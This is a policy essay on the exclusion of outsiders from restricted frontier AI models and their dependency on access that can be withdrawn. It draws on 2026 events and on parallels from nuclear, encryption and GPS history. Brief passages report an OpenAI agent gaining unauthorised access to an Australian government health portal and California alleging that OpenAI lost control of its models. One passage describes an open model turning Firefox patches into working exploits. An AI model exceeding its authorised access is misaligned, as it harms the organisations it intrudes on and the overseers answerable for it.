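AISI warns that a lag measured before a sudden jump doesn't predict how long others will take to repeat the jump, so adding 4 to 7 months to April 2026 doesn't show that open models had caught up with Mythos Preview by November. Later evidence supports the warning. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber skills. Z.ai had released the model's weights in August, so counting back from then puts it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

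Open models can already do some of what the restrictions are meant to prevent. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model, to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows the attacker where the flaw is. But for this narrower task, refusing to help security teams no longer does much to stop criminals who can spend that amount.

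Defenders benefit from open weights too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems during a test in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Hugging Face has engineers who can use such a model well. A critic quoted in the same article points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't, so equal access to an open model may still help the gang more. Open weights are therefore a good remedy for exclusion only when the excluded party has the skill to use them.

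### Mythos after 63 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public 63 days later. The exclusion was short for people who wanted a model of that general quality to write software or analyse contracts. Anthropic ended it even though rivals still had a reason to hurry and it had promised no date. This is good evidence that a developer may lift a restriction when it can.

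When Fable 5.2 came out in November, 216 days after the first announcement, its classifiers still blocked requests for cyber exploits. Anthropic had loosened the restriction several times by then, adding verification tiers and scanning products and blocking fewer requests. But each new version had the same kind of gate, so unapproved users still couldn't use the newest model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic could truthfully describe every step as a loosening, though these users may have remained as far from the frontier as before.

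It is too early to call this lasting exclusion. After seven months, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws the models had found, so the safety reason for the restriction still applied. But hospitals cannot tell when that reason will have lapsed, because no date or level of preparedness has been published. Some outsiders have even weaker prospects of access. In April, Anthropic turned down a member of a Chinese think tank who asked for access to Mythos, and better network security would probably not have changed that decision.

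### China closes some of its models

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so people excluded by American companies depend heavily on Chinese policy for an alternative. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure, and AI tools capable of attacking infrastructure or government networks. The most advanced models, as defined by thresholds for size and ranking, would need a licence.

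The draft is milder than those thresholds suggest. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Weights already public would stay public, and the commerce ministry promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. If officials grant those licences freely, little may change. But exporters had to register covered transfers immediately, while the consultation on the rest ran until 15 November.

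The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including attacks on infrastructure and government systems, and to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The ban on attack tools fits that reason better than the licence thresholds do, because a model can be large or popular without being dangerous. ChinaTalk regards the frontier-model controls as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. However, cheap open models had helped China win users around the world, and an opinion article in Businessstandard, written in July when Chinese officials were still discussing curbs, took their willingness to give up some of that influence as a sign that they might have real security concerns.

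Chinese developers began restricting their models before the draft became law. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, but promised to publish those of smaller versions. It also filtered the model's training data to remove offensive cyber skills while keeping defensive ones, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*.

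The developers could point to a genuine danger. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private has at least two other explanations. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so publishing its weights might soon have required a licence. Keeping them private also means that customers have to buy access through Alibaba's own cloud services. The decision was partly a return to the company's earlier practice. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* describes the previous flagship, from August, as the first of Alibaba's Max models with public weights.

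If this spread to every leading open-weight developer, the lag would no longer be stable. If the frontier rose by 15 points a year and open models did not improve, a gap of 8 points would grow to 23 in one year. That is a worst case, because smaller open versions will keep improving, other developers may start releasing leading open models, and a Chinese company that wants foreign customers still has good reason to publish weights.

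Removing offensive skills from open models may affect outsiders sooner. An open model could stay close to the frontier on a general index and still be unable to write the exploit a hospital needs to test its own network. A skilled attacker could probably retrain the model to restore that ability more easily than most hospitals could. Z.ai took a milder approach with GLM-5.3 by warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. This gives defenders some time and leaves them the skill, though attackers get it too.

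### India and the nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium it had made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. Those rules became stricter over time, and in 1992 the group decided that countries outside the recognised nuclear-weapon states could receive reactors and fuel only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors.

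India couldn't satisfy that condition without giving up its weapons. It also couldn't become a recognised nuclear-weapon state, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 reserves that status for countries that tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one seven years after that date, so it couldn't earn the status through good conduct.

The exclusion lasted 34 years. India built its own reactors, partly by copying the Canadian design, and tested more weapons in 1998. By 2008 it was so short of uranium that many of its reactors ran at around half capacity. In September of that year the suppliers' group granted India a waiver, after the United States lobbied for it. India had agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary pause in testing.

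Those commitments had some safety value, but the exclusion ended largely because it had begun to hurt the group's own members. The United States now wanted India as a strategic partner, and exporters wanted to sell it reactors. The danger had not passed, since India had far more nuclear weapons in 2008 than in 1974. The waiver let India buy from the group's members but still gave it no say in the rules. India applied to join the group in 2016, and China opposed its membership.

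The nuclear export restrictions on India are good evidence that a rule can last for decades if it has no end date and nobody revises its threshold. They are less useful for predicting how long a restriction on AI would work, because a few suppliers controlled uranium and reactor parts, and inspectors could track these materials, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. India had also already done what the exporters feared, while most people excluded from AI models have not done what those restrictions are meant to prevent.

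An AI restriction also wouldn't need to last nearly as long as India's to do comparable damage to someone who had no substitute, because AI models become outdated faster than reactor designs. A reactor design from the 1970s could still produce useful electricity in 2008, so it was a tolerable substitute for a new one. At the current rate of progress, being 34 months behind the AI frontier would mean a gap of more than 40 points, larger than the gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.

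### Weakened encryption

For decades the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications. From 1992 it quickly approved software that used keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore offered Americans a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else a weaker "export-grade" version.

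The 40-bit limit gave less protection over time. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used computers at his work to break a message encrypted with the export version in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the limit exposed foreign customers to ordinary criminals as well as to American intelligence.

Foreign rivals did more than officials to end the restriction. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies were losing customers to products their government couldn't control, and they lobbied hard for change. In January 2000 the government removed most controls on ordinary commercial software. Opposition from domestic industry probably explains why the restriction ended so much sooner than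 India's exclusion.

The effects of the export controls lasted longer because many websites kept supporting the weak ciphers so that old foreign browsers could still connect. The code stayed in place after people had forgotten why it was there. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited it, FREAK and Logjam. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could trick them into using an export-grade key, then break it and read the traffic. For FREAK, breaking the key took hours and about $100 of rented computing. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) found that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable to Logjam. Americans as well as foreigners were at risk, fifteen years after the controls had largely ended.

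AI restrictions may not end as easily as those on encryption did. A small team could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so foreign companies could replace the American product almost at once. A frontier model takes enormous computing power to train and has far fewer rivals. The safety case for restricting a model that writes exploits is also stronger than the case for limiting encryption to 40-bit keys ever was, because such a model can do direct damage to others. Strong encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and the American government restricted it to preserve its own ability to spy.

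The encryption flaws also came from a weak option that engineers had deliberately built into a shared standard, and restricting an AI model doesn't create such an option. The closer parallel is the software that people write or check with a weaker model while they wait for access. A hospital may keep its patient-records system for fifteen years. If the supplier couldn't use a better model to look for flaws when it wrote the code, later access will help only if someone goes back and checks.

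## Dependency on access that can be withdrawn

*Dependency* is reliance on a capability that another party can withdraw at will and that the user can't reasonably replace. For example, a hospital that waited months for access to a better model can lose it in an afternoon. If the hospital has organised its work around the model by then, losing access can do more damage than exclusion would have done.

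Dependency requires both conditions. A hospital that drafts letters with Claude relies on Anthropic but isn't dependent on it, because several other models write letters well enough. The hospital may have only one electricity supplier, but in most countries the law stops that supplier from cutting it off arbitrarily. Dependency also differs from ordinary trade, where both sides would lose something comparable if either stopped trading. If Anthropic closed the account of a hospital in Nairobi, the hospital might have to rebuild its security monitoring, while Anthropic would lose one of its many customers.

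A rough measure of dependency is what a cut-off would cost the user:

C = L × t + S

A cut-off costs the user Lt + S, where L is the loss for each month without the capability, t is the number of months needed to replace it, and S is the one-off cost of switching. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank would lose $1 million a month, need ten months to find a replacement and spend $2 million on the switch. A cut-off would cost it $12 million, and whoever controls its access could in principle demand any concession that costs the bank less than that. If the bank dismisses the engineers who used to do this work, a replacement might take eighteen months, which would raise the cost to $20 million and give the supplier more leverage without any action on its part.

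### Freedom that rests on goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to dependency even when nobody ever withdraws access. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom is *non-domination*, meaning that nobody else has the unchecked power to interfere in one's choices. His example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases. The slave suffers no interference, so he counts as free on the common view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. But he has to keep the master in a good mood, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit later extended the idea to relations between states.

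A user whose supplier can withdraw access at will, without any check, is unfree in that respect, however generous the supplier is. The same reasoning applies to a slave with a kind master, although dependence on an AI account has nothing like the moral weight of slavery.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a supplier will almost certainly never withdraw a model, its customers are almost as free as if they owned it. This seems right about the expected loss, which is C multiplied by the chance of a cut-off, but it can miss what people do to keep that chance low. In October 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained why her government doesn't require AI developers to give it access to their models. She said that access alone doesn't give a complete picture of the risks and, according to CNA's *Singapore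 studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, that a rigid requirement could lead companies to cooperate less. No company is known to have threatened Singapore. The government still considered how companies might react when it decided what to demand of them, although Teo's first reason might have been enough by itself.

A more general objection is that all specialisation involves reliance. Surgeons don't make their own scalpels, and a country that made everything itself would be much poorer. This is a good argument against aiming for self-sufficiency, but reliance becomes domination when leaving is difficult and nothing restrains the supplier. Surgeons avoid this because they can quickly switch to another scalpel company, and a court can make a supplier deliver what it has promised. A remedy therefore needs only to make leaving easier or to restrain the supplier.

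### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how governments exploit networks that private companies built for trade. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because users want to connect where others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, and can shut others out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

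Banks use SWIFT, a Belgian messaging service, to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Frontier AI has similar chokepoints. A few companies, most of them American, run the best models on their own servers, so a supplier can cut off service by changing a setting. The June directive gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. Hosted models can also produce a panopticon effect. A bank that uses one to check its code for weaknesses reveals both the code and the weaknesses to the supplier. Developers have good reason to monitor use, because that is how they catch attackers, and a contract can limit what records they keep. But a foreign bank still has to trust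 that the supplier's government won't demand those records.

Other countries also control technology that American AI depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including the ones that train American models. But chip factories already have many of these machines, so a Dutch export ban would take a long time to affect American AI. The Netherlands could therefore do little in the first week after losing access to a model, when a hospital or bank would most need help.

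An AI model is easier to leave than SWIFT because a bank needs the payment network that other banks use, while a company loses little by using a different model from everyone else. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that the start-up Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek during the June shutdown. Dependency is probably weak for ordinary tasks like Lindy's and strong for the few tasks that no other model does nearly as well, such as finding previously unknown flaws in a bank's software.

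### How outsiders fared in 2026

European bank supervisors asked for access almost immediately. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have technology like Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to The Indian Express' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Eight days later the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the European Union to ask either Anthropic or the Trump administration for access. He also said that businesses could come to depend on state assistance, according to Canepa's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*. A German bank might already depend on a US company, and on Theurer's account it would also need a government willing to request access on its behalf.

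By mid-May, large American banks were fixing scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, and Japan's three largest banks expected access within about two weeks. Euro area banks still had no access. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told them that lacking it was no excuse for inaction, according to CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks*. He wanted them to fix even minor flaws quickly, which they could do without Mythos.

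India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of the country's banks on 23 April, together with officials from the central bank and the national cyber agency, CERT-In. Commentators have called it an emergency meeting, though the government described it more mildly. According to Mint's *FM Nirmala Sitharaman asks banks to bolster cyber defences, report threats*, she told the banks to hire specialists, report suspicious activity at once and share threat intelligence in real time, none of which required access to the model.

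In June Anthropic reportedly extended access to its Mythos model to several Indian agencies, including CERT-In, which had asked for it. Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* puts the number of Indian organisations with access in single digits. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said that India was still talking to the United States about joining Project Glasswing, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). He may have meant wider access, or the June directive may have interrupted the agencies' access. In either case, India was negotiating with the US government over a private company's product. Krishnan also estimated that existing models could do 60% to 70% of the security testing India wanted.

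On 5 May, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the government had no access to Mythos, knew of no local bank that did, and did "not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model". The government couldn't test Mythos and relied on published evaluations and on partners who could test it. It was also developing its own tools to avoid depending on any single outside party. The ministry was calmer than the German supervisors, partly because it thought that GPT-5.5 already had comparable capabilities and was easier to access.

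Membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, helped countries get access but gave them no right to it. In April the central banks of Australia and New Zealand could say only that they were monitoring Mythos, according to Mint's *Cybersecurity threat*. Organisations in both countries were due to get access in the June expansion. Also in June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health portal. The government learned of it about three months later, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*. A close ally with access to the best tools can still depend on an American company to tell it that it has been attacked.

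Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI* lists 14 of the "more than 15" countries in the June expansion. Eight are in Europe, three are the Five Eyes members Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the rest are Japan, South Korea and India. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, where more than two billion people live.

The list leaves some countries unnamed, and one of them could be African or Latin American. Banks in Lagos and Lima get the repairs to shared software but can't use the model on their own networks, and their governments have less to offer in return for access than those of Germany or Japan.

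Not all outsiders wanted the model released to everyone. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that uncontrolled availability would itself be a systemic risk, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. In an October interview, Singapore's security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that every country depends on the big technology companies and argued for controlling who can use the most advanced tools. These governments could accept restrictions and still object to having no say in the restrictions.

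### The British testing dispute

Britain's AISI is the best-funded government agency for testing AI. Its early access to models began as a June 2023 promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that had no settled legal framework behind it, according to TNW's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting AISI test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald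 Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. That is a plausible safety reason for a short delay, since a leak from a partner would be most dangerous before those systems were secured. It's less clear that the request explains why AISI didn't test Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gave AISI no reason. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the block was never complete.

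The Telegraph first reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that AISI would keep its access. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the change to Narayan's lobbying. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III. AISI then tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release, so the new arrangement has worked at least once.

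The dispute lasted about six weeks and probably did little direct harm. But it fits Pettit's account closely, because Britain lost access without a hearing and regained it through persuasion, and no rule prevents this from happening again. Asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

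### What GPS shows about access and rivals

Giving more people accounts reduces exclusion, but it also makes more people dependent on access that can be withdrawn. Restricting access can reduce dependency, because people who are left out have a reason to build their own systems. The history of satellite navigation supports both claims, with some complications.

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let civilians use it for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, which could put a user about 100 metres from their true position. When President Clinton ended the practice, typical accuracy improved to within about 20 metres. By then the practice achieved little, because ground stations, some run by the US Coast Guard, were already broadcasting corrections.

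This should have weakened outsiders' interest in alternatives if they had cared only about signal quality. But the European Union went ahead with its own system, Galileo, and China with BeiDou. The United States could still deny GPS in a particular region, and both wanted a system it didn't control. This is some evidence that governments care about domination as well as interference, though Europe also wanted the jobs and the technology.

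Free access to GPS made Galileo harder to finance. A private consortium was supposed to pay for much of Galileo, but the plan collapsed in 2007, partly because few customers would pay for a service that GPS already provided for free. European taxpayers paid instead. Galileo began service in December 2016, more than sixteen years after the civilian GPS signal improved, at a cost of roughly €10 billion. BeiDou completed its global network in 2020.

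The result was good for nearly everyone. An ordinary phone now combines signals from several satellite navigation systems, so switching between them takes almost no effort. When a fault shut down Galileo's service for about a week in July 2019, most users continued on the other systems. Countries that could never have afforded their own satellites also became less dependent, because the rivals' basic signals are free to all.

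Dependence on AI would be a harder problem than dependence on satellite navigation, for two reasons. First, an AI company can see each customer and cut off a single one, whereas a satellite broadcasts to everyone below it and keeps no record of who is listening. Second, a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more, but a model falls behind the frontier within months, so a country that builds its own model has to keep paying to replace it.

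### Mistral and the price of an alternative

Mistral's decision to develop a cybersecurity model after European banks failed to get Mythos looks like an early version of the Galileo response. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European allies demanding access to American models while building defence AI of their own. These are mostly plans, and building models costs much more than planning them. A better test will come once European banks have access to American models. If they keep paying for Mistral's model, they value the independence. If they stop, Mistral will have the same problem as Galileo's investors, and European governments may have to be its main customers.

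The model could be useful without matching Mythos. Suppose a fallback can do 65% of the work, the middle of Krishnan's range for India. In the earlier example, the bank's monthly loss falls from $1 million to $350,000, and the total cost of a cut-off falls from $12 million to $5.5 million. A second-rate alternative would remove more than half of the supplier's leverage. This overstates the benefit if the missing 35% includes the hardest flaws to find, which are the ones a hostile state is most likely to use.

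Mistral also trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia. The US government could make Mistral's next model harder to train by restricting access to those chips, though it couldn't switch off a model that Mistral already runs.

Few countries can afford even this degree of independence. The 10,000 to 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model would cost $300 million to $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, before electricity, buildings and staff. By comparison, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA, 2026) announced a further S$30 million (about US$23 million) over five years for a regional centre that responds to cybersecurity incidents in Southeast Asia. The centre doesn't build models, but the same sum would buy fewer than 800 chips. Those could run a large open-weight model for many agencies but would be far too few to train one.

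A government without that kind of money has to choose among models built by others. So does a small hospital in a rich country, which will depend on an outside provider even if its government builds a national model.

### What each remedy removes

The usual remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | The developer's power to switch off or monitor a copy that the user runs | Reliance on others for newer models, chips and skilled staff |
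| Domestic model | A foreign company's or government's direct control over access | Foreign chips, a probable lag, and the home government's power over users |
| Several suppliers | Any one company's power | The power of a government that all the suppliers must obey |
| Contractual guarantees | The company's freedom to withdraw without notice or good reason | Government orders that override the contract |
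| Pooled regional capacity | A cost that no member could bear alone | The members' power over one another |

Open weights protect best against a sudden cut-off and are the cheapest option for poor countries. They also remove the developer's ability to stop an abuser, so they are a bad remedy for the most dangerous capabilities. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East adds that users of open weights still can't see the training data or rule out a hidden backdoor, and describes the choice as one between two kinds of dependency. Both dependencies are real, but dependency on an account is more urgent, because a user who loses the account can't keep running the model while looking for something better, as a user with downloaded weights can. China's proposed export rules could reduce the supply of new open models.

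Using several suppliers protects a hospital well if one of them raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Using both OpenAI and Anthropic gives poor protection against the US government, however, since the White House made the same request of both in the British dispute. A hospital that wants protection from the American or Chinese government needs at least one fallback outside that country's control.

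Contracts are most useful to small customers, who can't build their own alternative. A hospital could ask for ninety days' notice before losing access, help moving its data, and a list of the reasons the supplier may end access. The contract should still let the supplier act immediately against an account that attackers have taken over. But no clause would have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic had to obey the directive. Only an agreement between governments could limit the power to issue such directives, and the weaker government may have trouble enforcing it.

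A domestic model puts the power to withdraw access in the user's own country. This helps a national bank whose government wants it to succeed, but it may not help a journalist whose government wants to silence her. She may be safer with a foreign supplier.

Pooling money regionally makes sense for countries that can't pay alone, but each member then depends on staying in the group. Britain helped fund and build Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the European Union. The British government estimated that its own system would cost £3 billion to £5 billion, and abandoned the idea in 2020. A regional AI centre could lessen this risk by letting each member keep a copy of the models it helped pay for.

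Every few months, a hospital should spend a day using whichever fallback it has chosen. Monitoring will be slightly worse that day, but the hospital will learn, while it can still switch back, how long a real replacement would take.

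## Who should decide: companies, governments or international bodies

A fallback protects a hospital from a bad decision about its access, but someone still has to make that decision. People often confuse the questions of who knows enough to decide well, who has the right to decide, and who must answer for the result. Anthropic's engineers know better than almost any official what Mythos can do, but they weren't elected and, unlike Congress, have no right to make rules for Americans. Few members of Congress have the technical knowledge to read an exploit.

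The knowledge needed to decide who gets access is spread across different organizations. A developer knows its model, an intelligence service may know that an applicant is a front for a hostile state, and a hospital knows which old machines it depends on.

A gatekeeper is *legitimate* if it has a right to decide, which gives even the people it refuses some reason to accept its decision. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued that an international body can have this right without a world election if it respects basic rights, achieves more than the feasible alternatives and follows its own procedures. *Accountability* is separate from legitimacy. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Keohane explain that people can hold those in power to account only if they have standards to judge them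 by, information about what they did, and a way to penalise them. A court's power to fine a gatekeeper is therefore of little use if the gatekeeper keeps its criteria secret.

### Companies: knowledge without a mandate

Developers see a model's training, its test results and the requests that users send. They can also change a safeguard without waiting for a legislature, as Anthropic did in June. But they know much less about applicants for access. They can check a security certificate, but they can't easily discover that an ordinary-looking contractor works for a foreign intelligence service.

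The companies mostly cite the public interest when explaining how they choose partners. Anthropic has favoured organisations with widely used code and good security, and weighs the legal environment they work in. OpenAI asks biology users for research with a clear public benefit. These criteria are sensible, but applying them means judging whose infrastructure matters most and which countries' legal systems to trust. Democracies usually leave such judgments to public bodies. The companies also want large customers and good relations with the US government, and a rejected applicant can't tell how much those interests affected the decision.

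A business may choose its customers when the people it refuses can buy elsewhere. A locksmith, for example, needs no mandate to refuse to sell lock picks to a stranger he distrusts if the stranger can go to another locksmith. This is a much less convincing defence of AI companies when one or two of them control a tool that hospitals need for their safety, because by refusing customers they decide who gets protection.

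OpenAI has asked for mandatory government evaluation of advanced systems, and one of its executives told Politico that no laboratory should make such decisions alone. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* is skeptical of this position, because a company that shares the decision with the government benefits from the government's authority and can still help keep competitors out. An executive may sincerely want less responsibility and also see the commercial advantage.

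Outsiders have begun to hold developers to account for safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over incidents in which, the state says, the company lost control of its models. OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems. The evaluators examine whether the models behave properly and whether safeguards work, but OpenAI still doesn't have to explain to anyone why it refused a particular customer, so neither development helps a ministry that it has turned away.

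### An order that disclaims licensing

The US government began to take a share of these decisions on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set up a voluntary arrangement with three main parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
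- The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a bank that doesn't become a trusted partner can't use the order to challenge its exclusion. Just Security points out that the order also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long "early" access may last, so a model could in principle remain restricted to trusted partners indefinitely.

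Early readers disagreed about how much the order would change. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, described it as a small extension of existing practice, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. On this reading, the companies were still in charge. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days with a model, but the administration cut this to 30 after technology executives objected.

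That became harder to believe on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Her source said OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. In a memo obtained by The Information, Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach. The voluntary framework the order had called for did not exist yet.

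OpenAI's public statement on 26 June was milder. The company said it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could simply mean that officials had received a list of names. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

Six days later the White House launched Gold Eagle, and reports soon appeared that it would control who got frontier models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, that the government would now have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

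The official documents partly support the report. The White House's launch announcement (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, checks them and coordinates repairs. This matches the order, which created the clearinghouse in one section and dealt with trusted partners in another. Neither document gives Gold Eagle a role in approving customers.

But the government does seem to have cleared partner lists by another route. The evidence comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that sued on 1 September for the framework, the names of participants and the legal authority behind it, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government sent the group an index of 30 records but withheld all the records in full. A small site's account of the index,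 Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), describes 28 of them as messages sent to AI laboratories to identify trusted partners cleared for pre-release access to a covered model. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners about three weeks before Gold Eagle began.

CNBC's sources were therefore probably right that officials approve partners, but probably wrong, or at least imprecise, about which programme does it. The government says in the index that the partner names come from confidential customer lists it received, which implies that companies propose names and officials clear them. Nobody outside the process knows whether officials have ever rejected a name. The White House's denial may also be accurate, because it referred to releases, and approving early customers isn't the same as approving a public release.

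### Licensing without a statute

Many critics call the result licensing. A licence is permission required before acting, with a penalty for acting without it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the June controls on Anthropic supplied the penalty and made every later request a threat. The criticism also comes from the free-market R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

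The legal argument is that a president can ask a company for a favour without a statute but needs one to punish it for refusing. The executive order cites no AI licensing statute, and Just Security expects courts would quickly stop a mandatory scheme that lacked one. In the index, the government listed only one record as covering its legal authority, a draft of the executive order from May, and withheld it as privileged.

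Whether the scheme is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic is the only company known to have done so. It refused a request to take Fable 5 down and received an order with penalties the same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, almost certainly with that order in mind. But officials also had a specific worry about Fable, so the order doesn't prove that they would punish a company merely for declining a review. No one has reported a similar penalty since.

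"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, and how early partners still seem to get access. It fits public releases less clearly, because the only evidence there is one request and one reported approval. The word also makes the process sound clearer than it was. Applicants for an ordinary licence can read the requirements, but FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from an American think tank, said in June that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get approval.

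### Seven pages that outsiders can't read

Officials finished the framework at the end of July and went through it at the White House on 4 August with large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Open models are exempt. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. Several officials would share the review, with no single office in charge.

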